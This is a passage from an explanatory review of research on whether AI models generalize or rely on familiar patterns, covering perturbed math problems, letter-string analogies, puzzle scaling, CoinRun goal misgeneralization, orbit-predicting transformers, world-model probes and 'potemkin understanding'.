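| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse on questions with new names and numbers. New numbers lowered scores more than new names, which had little effect on their own. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation.

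These drops are weaker evidence than they first appear. The researchers' statistical test treated the score on the originals as exact, but a score from 100 questions is an estimate. A model with a true accuracy of 87% would often score three or four points higher or lower by chance. In 2025, Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued for a test that accounts for this uncertainty, and it finds no significant drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that the drops are not significant if one accepts the critics' assumptions. None of the five models that scored above 90% on the originals lost more than 3.7 points.

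The results on the longer problems are also largely inconclusive. A problem with two extra clauses takes more steps to solve, so we should expect anyone to score lower. Still, o1-preview's score barely changed, which shows that the smaller models' steep drops don't occur in all language models.

Adding irrelevant details hurt performance far more, by too much to be explained by chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on the first day, 58 on the second, and twice the first day's number on the third, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and a smaller model, Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. In another question, Liam is buying school supplies, and the irrelevant detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. When asked what he should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

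Liam's question has only one sensible reading, but some of the others are ambiguous. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini left the donated items out of the cost. A pupil might do the same, reasonably assuming that a teacher would mention the donation only if it mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so we don't know how much of the drop in scores people would share. They did give two small models eight worked examples with irrelevant additions, which should have made it clear that such details could be ignored. One model did no better and the other did slightly worse, which is evidence against ambiguity as the explanation.

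### The dispute over letter strings

The most detailed argument of this kind is about a puzzle that Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet. Harder versions require another step, such as applying the rule to doubled letters or to a string that runs backwards.

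*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on a new set of such puzzles. GPT-3 did better than the students overall, mainly because of its lead on the simplest puzzles. It also matched or beat them on most of three other kinds of analogy. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that appeared without any training aimed at it.

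GPT-3 might have relied on having seen the alphabet countless times to solve letter puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried a made-up alphabet and larger steps between letters. People still did well, but GPT-3 mostly did poorly. It did well only on puzzles that involve removing a repeated letter, which can be solved without knowing the order of the letters.

Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger version with 263 people and three GPT models. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols such as % and &, and printed the new alphabet with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models did worse with the strange ones, especially those with symbols. GPT-4 passed the comprehension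 check almost perfectly, and when given one of the new alphabets, it named the next letter or symbol every time.

The contrast was much weaker on harder puzzles. People also did badly when a puzzle combined symbols with a further step, and everybody did badly on the hardest puzzles with every alphabet. In the first comparison, GPT-3's lead on the simplest ordinary puzzles depended partly on whom the researchers had recruited, since Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on those puzzles than the students did.

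Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered puzzles test counting. They argued that using a reordered alphabet requires converting each letter into its position in the list, and that language models are known to count badly. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, and failure would be weak evidence of poor analogical reasoning. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it mostly used to look up letter positions. This version did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

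Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles do not require counting. In one made-up alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n, the string b f z t changes to b f z n, and the solver must change p d i c in the same way. The solver only has to find c in the printed alphabet and read off the next letter, s, without knowing that p is the 21st letter. GPT-4 got a perfect score at naming the next letter without using code, which supports their answer. Difficulty with counting is a better explanation for errors on puzzles with larger steps between letters, such as Hodel and West's.

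The experiment with code has another difficulty. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, but they didn't give that instruction when it worked with code, and it then usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The improvement could have come from the code, the extra writing, or both. Letting GPT-4 write out its steps without running code would separate the two effects.

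The detailed scores fit a narrower claim. With steps of one letter, GPT-4 with code solved 37 of 40 puzzles that involved extending a string, finding the next or previous letter, or dropping a repeated one. It solved only 3 of 20 that involved repairing or sorting a string, where numerical positions help less. But people's scores showed a broadly similar pattern, and in 23 of its 50 errors over the whole experiment, GPT-4 applied a valid but less abstract rule. For instance, it might swap the second and fourth letters, as in the puzzle's example, when the intended rule was to sort the letters.

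GPT-3 could solve ordinary letter-string problems about as well as students, but the tests with altered alphabets show that this success depended heavily on the familiar order when the models had to answer immediately. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could reach a human level on reordered alphabets with more help. They did not test symbols with code, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models. None of these experiments shows how a model arrives at its answers.

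### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, led to a similar argument about what a test demands. The researchers varied the size of puzzles but kept the rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same procedure works for any number of disks, so someone who could follow it reliably would take longer with a bigger stack but would still solve the puzzle. The reasoning models they tested did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size they showed what the researchers called "complete accuracy collapse".

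Critics objected that the bigger puzzles require very long answers. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that has to write out every move may reach its output limit before it finishes. Even without that limit, small errors add up. If a model got each move right with probability 0.999, it would solve the five-disk puzzle without a mistake 97% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time, and the fifteen-disk puzzle practically never. Its scores would collapse even though it followed the right procedure almost perfectly at every size.

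A tester could avoid a long answer to the Tower of Hanoi by asking for a short program that prints the moves. But many textbooks contain such programs, so a model could pass by reproducing one.

The critics also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution. Under the usual rules, six pairs of people can't cross in a boat that holds three. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle is not evidence about a model's reasoning, so those items should not count.

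These objections weaken the result but don't refute it. Quanta Magazine cites further evidence that reasoning models can fail even when they have the necessary procedure and enough computation to carry it out, and Tal Linzen's laboratory at New York University published results similar to Apple's. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks Apple had found the models' "inference horizon", the limit on how far their training lets them follow steps. He thinks newer models have extended this horizon, mostly without learning the procedures themselves.

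Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong and that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". He blames such findings on a training quirk in older models. He may be right, but the article doesn't report any rerun of the tests to back this up, and he said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

Both men expect newer models to do better at the original puzzle sizes, so rerunning the test at those sizes would not show which of them is right. If Kambhampati is right, scores should still collapse on bigger puzzles, or on new puzzles with unfamiliar rules, even after testers allow for the length of the answer. If newer models have really learned to carry out procedures, their scores should decline gradually as small errors accumulate.

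### What a smaller drop can mean

Some of the drops were already small by late 2024. GPT-4o's score barely fell when the numbers in school problems changed, and o1-preview did as well on the longer problems as on the ordinary ones. Adding irrelevant information still lowered o1-preview's score by about 15 points. These models are two years old, so their scores don't indicate how often a 2026 model makes the same mistakes.

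If a newer model adds as well in base 9 as in base 10, it may have a more general method of addition, but it could equally have been trained on many base 9 examples, perhaps because researchers had drawn attention to the problem. Altered questions become familiar once they are published. A published template is an especially good source of training material, since anyone can use it to produce thousands of examples.

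Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a model called Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, made from different templates than the test problems. Its score rose slightly on test problems with one extra clause but fell on problems with two. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the model was getting better at long problems.

Freshly written questions help show whether a model's high score comes from practice or from a better method. If the writers finish the questions after the model's training data ends and keep them private, the model can't have seen them. If it then scores clearly lower on them than on old questions of the same difficulty, that suggests contamination. GSM1K, for example, is a fresh set that imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K. The comparison only works if the difficulty matches, which the writers can check by giving both sets to people.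 Keeping the questions private also means that other researchers can't inspect them for mistakes.

Webb and colleagues had to address possible contamination in their reply, because the GPT-4 they used had training data up to December 2023 and Hodel and West had published their puzzles that August. So they made up another alphabet and tested the version with code on it, with nearly identical results. They also tested an older GPT-4, without code, whose data ended in April 2023, and it did about as badly as the newer one. The published puzzles had evidently not helped the newer model much.

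Even new questions can't rule out every shortcut. Webb and colleagues invented one of their tests from scratch. The solver works out the pattern in a grid of numbers and fills in the last cell. They argued that GPT-3's success on it could not be mimicry, because nothing like it had been on the internet. Lewis and Mitchell then moved the empty cell to other places in the grid. People scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones. GPT-4 fell from 81% to 48%, although it could correctly locate the empty cell in any of the nine positions of a simple grid.

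Leaving the last cell empty makes a grid easier for a model trained to continue text, because the answer is also the next item in the text. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's performance, which suggests that it was not relying on familiar numbers. The original grids were new to GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the layout still gave these models help that the human participants didn't need.

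To find out whether a smaller drop reflects a better method, a tester therefore needs new kinds of alteration as well as new questions. If a model does well in base 9, the tester can try a number system with an unusual carrying rule, and write the questions after training has ended. A model with a general method should cope about as well as people given the same instructions, while one that had only practised base 9 should struggle. Some doubt remains with a commercial model, because outsiders can't search its training data for something similar. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how rare any of their own changed conditions were in the text the models learned from.

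## Models trained on worlds with known rules

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown training data by training a model themselves in a world whose rules they control, such as a video game or a simulated solar system. They then know which situations appeared in training, can create new ones that follow the same rules, and can work out the right answer in each. But these models and worlds are small, so the results are a better guide to how training works than to any particular chatbot.

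In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there.

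The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right because that had always led to the coin in training.

The number of coins collected hides this failure, because an agent running right hits many coins by accident. In a later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

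Heading right and heading for the wall would look the same in all of these levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to tell them apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going right. But a second component of the agent, which estimated how much reward to expect from each situation, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to these estimates. The two components learned different things from the same rewards, and neither learned to value the coin.

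Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Variety helps because the agent then trains on levels where going right isn't enough to get the coin.

Sometimes the training doesn't determine which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the agent could not have learned which from its training.

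### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of force that also applied to other problems. In their 2025 paper on the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned the law behind them, as part of a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the domain that produced its data.

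A transformer (the type of network behind most LLMs) with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position in sequences from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, and its sequence recorded their positions every week or every six months. On systems not used in training, the model's R² (the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for) was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

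The transformer was very good at predicting orbits. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead. This R² is weaker evidence of its accuracy, because planets often don't move far between observations. According to the paper's error figures, repeating the last position would give an R² of about 0.998, measured against guessing each orbit's average position.

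The new task was to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the transformer on our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in a larger collection of 10,000 solar systems. To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one galaxy the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. In another it was proportional to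 sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

These formulas are not worth interpreting in detail, because this kind of search returns a formula for any set of numbers. Getting five different ones may only mean that the predictions followed no simple law.

Vafa and colleagues also tested a very simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the force at a new point from the two most similar points with known forces. Its predictions were good, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from them in all five galaxies. So the examples were sufficient for a model that was given the right quantities, and symbolic regression could find the law when the predictions followed it.

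The comparison was not entirely fair, because the comparison model was given each planet's mass, while the transformer was given only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer could infer practically nothing about it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in several ways. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass no longer mattered. In the larger test, they included two known forces from every system on which they tested the transformer. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

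The researchers ran a smaller version of the test with three commercial reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with ten of the forces filled in, and had to supply the rest. Most results were poor. However, the researchers labeled the forces only as "outcomes" in the prompt, so a model could have known Newton's law without applying it here.

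### How the inductive bias probe works

The inductive bias probe uses many small, randomly generated tasks because a single new task might be unusually hard for reasons unrelated to the world model.

In this probe, a world model is a rule that assigns every input to a state. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a sequence of moves and the state is the resulting board. Different sequences can lead to the same board. If a model relies on the board when it learns something new, what it learns about one sequence should carry over to every other sequence that leads to the same board.

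To test this, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a label of 0 or 1 at random. They fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled sequences and recorded the labels it predicted for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 different datasets, starting from the original model each time. The probe only checks which sequences the model treats alike. It doesn't score the predictions as right or wrong, because the labels are arbitrary and a small dataset leaves many boards out.

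If m(x) is the label that the fine-tuned model predicts for input x, the two measures are:

- **Respecting state (R-IB)** = the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state.
- **Distinguishing state (D-IB)** = 1 − the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to different states.

Both probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. Suppose inputs A and B lead to one state and C leads to another. There are four ways to label the two states, so we use four small datasets. The table shows the predictions of an ideal learner and of one that wrongly groups B with C.

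| Dataset | Label for the state of A and B | Label for the state of C | Ideal learner: A, B, C | Flawed learner: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The ideal learner gives A and B the same label in all four datasets, so its R-IB is 1. It gives A and C the same label in two datasets and B and C the same label in two, so its D-IB is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The flawed learner gives A and B the same label in only two datasets, so its R-IB is 0.5. It gives A and C the same label in two datasets and B and C the same label in all four, so its D-IB is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The probe needs both measures because a model that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.

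By this formula, even an ideal learner's D-IB is only about 0.5, because two different states get the same random label half the time. However, the caption of the main results table lists 1 as perfect for both measures. Vafa and colleagues mention in an appendix that they rescaled the scores, but they don't give the formula. They also describe 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing, the reverse of the caption. Doubling D-IB would put the ideal learner at 1, but it would also put random guessing at 1, since random guesses disagree half the time too. The published scores are therefore best used for comparing models, assuming that higher is better, as in the caption. Because random guessing can also produce a high D-IB, a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is high too.

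For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers used a version of the probe based on the distance between the predictions for two inputs. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a simple world in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. They trained five types of network to predict the next move: two older designs (an RNN and an LSTM), a transformer, and two newer designs (Mamba and Mamba-2). The networks' top predictions were always legal moves on the five-position line, and 99.2% to 99.9% of them were legal in Othello.

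For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests on untrained networks, which started fine-tuning from random weights. The last column of the table is for a new task, judging whether black or white has more tiles.

| Network | R-IB on Othello, untrained → trained | D-IB on Othello, untrained → trained | Accuracy on the new task, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
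| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

On the five-position line, training improved both measures for every network except the transformer, whose D-IB fell. On Othello, training raised R-IB for every network except the transformer, but lowered D-IB for all five. From the probe alone, the transformer might seem to have learned nothing useful about boards from 20 million games.

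However, the networks had evidently learned something about the board that they could use on other tasks. One task was to judge whether black or white has more tiles, which depends on the whole board. Training on games raised the transformer's accuracy on this task from 75.4% to 95.6%. Training also helped every network on two other tasks about how the tiles were distributed over the board.

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores also do better on these three tasks. They combine the two measures into one ratio, R-IB ÷ (1 − D-IB), and report its correlation with accuracy on each task as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without saying whether the correlations are positive or negative. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. The negative correlations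 are largely due to the untrained RNN, whose ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. These figures don't support the claim that the probe predicts how well a network will transfer.

There is better evidence that the networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the board, the reproduced board often had some wrong tiles but allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The probe's results also fit this pattern. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five networks showed the same pattern in Othello and on the line, where the three middle positions allow the same moves. The flawed learner in the example above would behave this way if B and C allowed the same moves. The grouping makes sense because the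 networks were trained only to predict the next move.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued that the orbit transformer failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by 768 initially random numbers. Two neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the transformer had to learn from the data which positions were close together.

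Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to check how well the transformer had learned the coordinates. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers gives some quantity of interest. Unlike the inductive bias probe, it leaves the network unchanged. The best weighted sums recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. These estimates preserved the rough layout of space, but a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The researchers concluded that the transformer could not compute distances reliably, and so could not compute the force of gravity.

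They made three changes in their own transformers. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions had similar representations from the start. This made small errors build up when the transformer continued from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. So they added random noise to the positions during training, which made the transformer better at recovering from errors. Finally, they limited how many past positions it could use.

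The number of past positions the transformer could use largely determined what it learned. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

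Newton's laws show why two positions can be enough. For a short time step h, the next position is approximately

r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + h² × a(t),

where r(t) is the position at time t and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends it towards the star. A transformer that sees only the last two positions has little to fit an ellipse to, so calculating the bend is a natural way to predict the next one.

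The transformers with a longer context predicted orbits more accurately, but the force was harder to read from them. Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing a less Newtonian one.

This is good evidence that details of a model's design affect whether it represents forces, but the experiment was simpler than the original. Every planet orbited a star of the same mass, so its acceleration depended only on its position. In the original data, stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. A planet's last two positions would not be enough to predict its next one there, because the next position also depends on the star's mass.

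Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the original transfer task. They used linear probes to show that their models represented force, but didn't fine-tune the models to predict it, so we don't know whether the Newtonian model would do any better on that task. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a linear probe can show that a quantity is available inside a network, but not that the network uses it.

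### Whether fine-tuning can hide knowledge

The force test and the inductive bias probe both fine-tune the model before measuring it. If fine-tuning damages knowledge the model had, a later failure is poor evidence that the knowledge was missing. Having to learn a new task from a few examples would then be an auxiliary demand, like an unfamiliar answer format.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a transformer of the same size. They left its weights unchanged and used a linear probe to predict the force from its internal activity. They compared the probe with full fine-tuning and two other methods on 50 test sets of solar systems outside the range of the training data.

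| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 |

The unchanged transformer evidently contained a good deal of information about force. The linear probe was trained on true forces, so it might have learned to calculate them itself. But the same kind of probe did much worse with the raw positions, which suggests that most of the calculation took place inside the transformer.

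This casts doubt on the idea that the poor map of positions made the force impossible to compute. Liu and colleagues examined the numbers at the transformer's input, while Internò and colleagues got their best result much deeper in the network. The force was hard to read with a linear probe in the early layers and easier in later ones. The transformer's later layers may have corrected the poor map of positions at its input.

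Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Afterwards, the planet's speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the transformer, but the planet's mass was not. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun, while the original training data covered a wide range of stellar masses.

Narrow data could explain the failure on our own solar system, which has only one star. It is a less convincing explanation for the failure on the larger test that produced the false laws of gravity. According to their appendix, Vafa and colleagues sampled those 10,000 systems in the same way as the original training data, so the stars' masses varied, but the fine-tuned transformer still failed.

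The linear probe didn't recover Newton's law exactly either. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave a formula with the correct 1/r² term, plus a leftover expression involving the distance and the star's mass. The predictions were off by 24.5% on average.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted the course of a simulated supernova poorly. Almost no information about the total internal energy could be recovered from them with a linear probe, and the correlation was about 0.2 at most. After full fine-tuning it was 0.71, apparently because the network had learned the new task from scratch.

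Results for Othello give some evidence on whether more fine-tuning does more damage. Vafa and colleagues ran the inductive bias probe after 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps of fine-tuning. The transformer's R-IB was 0.71 after both 50 and 500 steps, and its D-IB barely changed. We would expect some decline if fine-tuning were gradually erasing what the transformer had learned about boards, but any damage could have happened in the first 50 steps.

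The two methods suit different purposes. To find out what a model has learned, it seems better to leave its weights alone, at least at first, because a failure after fine-tuning could be due to the fine-tuning. But a scientist who wants to fine-tune an orbit model for a new problem needs to know whether the model's knowledge will survive and be useful there. The results of Vafa and colleagues suggest that it often won't, whatever a linear probe finds beforehand.

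### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Some tests, such as moving the coin in CoinRun, avoid this difficulty because they need no further training. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used another in an earlier study of navigation, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes on a map of 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on these routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, without giving them the map.

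One transformer learned from shortest routes through the city, and another from random walks. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues show why with a variant of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs deep, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

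The researchers therefore looked for differences that a single move doesn't reveal. For instance, when two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, they can continue in the same ways, so a transformer with an accurate map should treat them alike. On a measure of this, where a perfect score is 1, the transformer trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

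Yet a linear probe correctly identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the first transformer and 99% of the time in the second. So a transformer can contain accurate information about the current location without consistently using it to determine which moves are possible. This is a good reason not to rely on linear probes alone, including in the dispute over orbits.

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the routes produced by the transformer trained on random walks. It included streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

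The last test introduced detours. At each step, with a certain probability, the researchers replaced the transformer's chosen direction with a random legal one that left the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
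| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The transformer's 69% in the second row is roughly what we would expect if a single detour nearly always ruined the trip. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 steps, and with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 68% of routes of that length have no detour.

The same study found a similar contrast in Othello. A transformer trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves, while one trained on artificially generated games still performed almost perfectly. As in CoinRun, more varied training seems to have helped.

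The taxi results don't show how much of the difference came from variety, because the transformer trained on random walks was also about 17 times larger and had about 39 times as much training data. Random turns were also normal in its training, so the detours were an easier test for it. It handled them well, but its map contained the impossible streets.

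## New tasks that need the same knowledge

Researchers can't control what a commercial LLM was trained on, but they can choose something it can already state and ask for a different use of it. For instance, any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. A tester could ask a model to do five things with this rule:

- State it.
- Classify an example. Can a triangle have sides of 2, 3 and 7? (No, because 2 + 3 is less than 7.)
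- Produce an example. Two sides are 7 and 2, so what could the other be? (Anything between 5 and 9.)
- Correct an example. Which change would make 2, 3 and 7 work? (Shortening the 7 to 4, for instance.)
- Use it in a further inference. Two towns lie 7 km and 2 km from a lighthouse. How far apart can they be? (At most 9 km.)

A model could state the rule by repeating a textbook sentence, but that sentence alone wouldn't be enough to answer the other questions. Those questions also require skills besides knowing the rule. Producing an example takes some search, and the lighthouse question doesn't mention triangles, so the solver has to notice that the rule applies.

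### Keystone questions

The question about sides of 7 and 2 comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o stated the rule correctly and then gave a length that breaks it.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain that exams work for people because people usually misunderstand a concept in one of a few ways. For example, someone might think that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. All of that person's haiku will be wrong in the same way, so one question about the second line will expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly.

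More formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a smallest set of items such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it agrees with the correct interpretation, f*, on every question in the test set S but not on all other questions. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were elaborate fronts with nothing behind them. A few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. If models can misunderstand it in other ways, the same questions may not reveal it.

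Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 27% of examples, and got 40% wrong both when writing examples to a specification and when editing them. (The paper gives 0.55 for classification because it doubles that error rate, so that guessing scores 1.) The table shows four of the models, with the doubling removed.

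| Model | Examples misclassified | Own examples wrong | Edits wrong | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ...". The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have worked, but GPT-4o chose "soft", which sounds more like the endings of the other two lines, "frost" and "lost". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

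The last column of the table comes from a separate test of self-consistency. Each model wrote true and false examples of every concept, then classified its own examples in a new conversation. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting notions of the same concept. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek-R1 classified its own examples consistently almost every time and still failed half of its edits. Either its mistakes were consistent, or the edits were difficult for reasons unrelated to the concept.

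Some of the tasks did have such difficulties. In game theory, some problems required a model to write a 3 × 3 table of payoffs in which every number differs and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal (nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse). Two models failed every game-theory problem of this type. For the psychological biases, models had to judge whether the writers of Reddit posts showed a given bias, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misclassified 31% of these posts. Experts accepted every example of a bias that it wrote and every edit it made, so the posts may just have been hard to judge.

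A single correct definition is also weak evidence that a model understands a concept, as the researchers acknowledge. In a simulation, models that had defined a concept correctly went on to answer all ten further classification questions correctly 19% of the time. This rose to 40% when the models also had to get four classifications right first, which the researchers call a modest gain. But getting all ten right is a high standard, because a model that was right 95% of the time on each question would do so only about 60% of the time.

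In another procedure, models wrote and answered new questions related to exam questions they had got right, then graded their own answers, including some they had deliberately spoiled. About 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. However, the procedure counts any slip as a misunderstanding. In their example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong, a counting slip that many people who know what a cousin is would also make.

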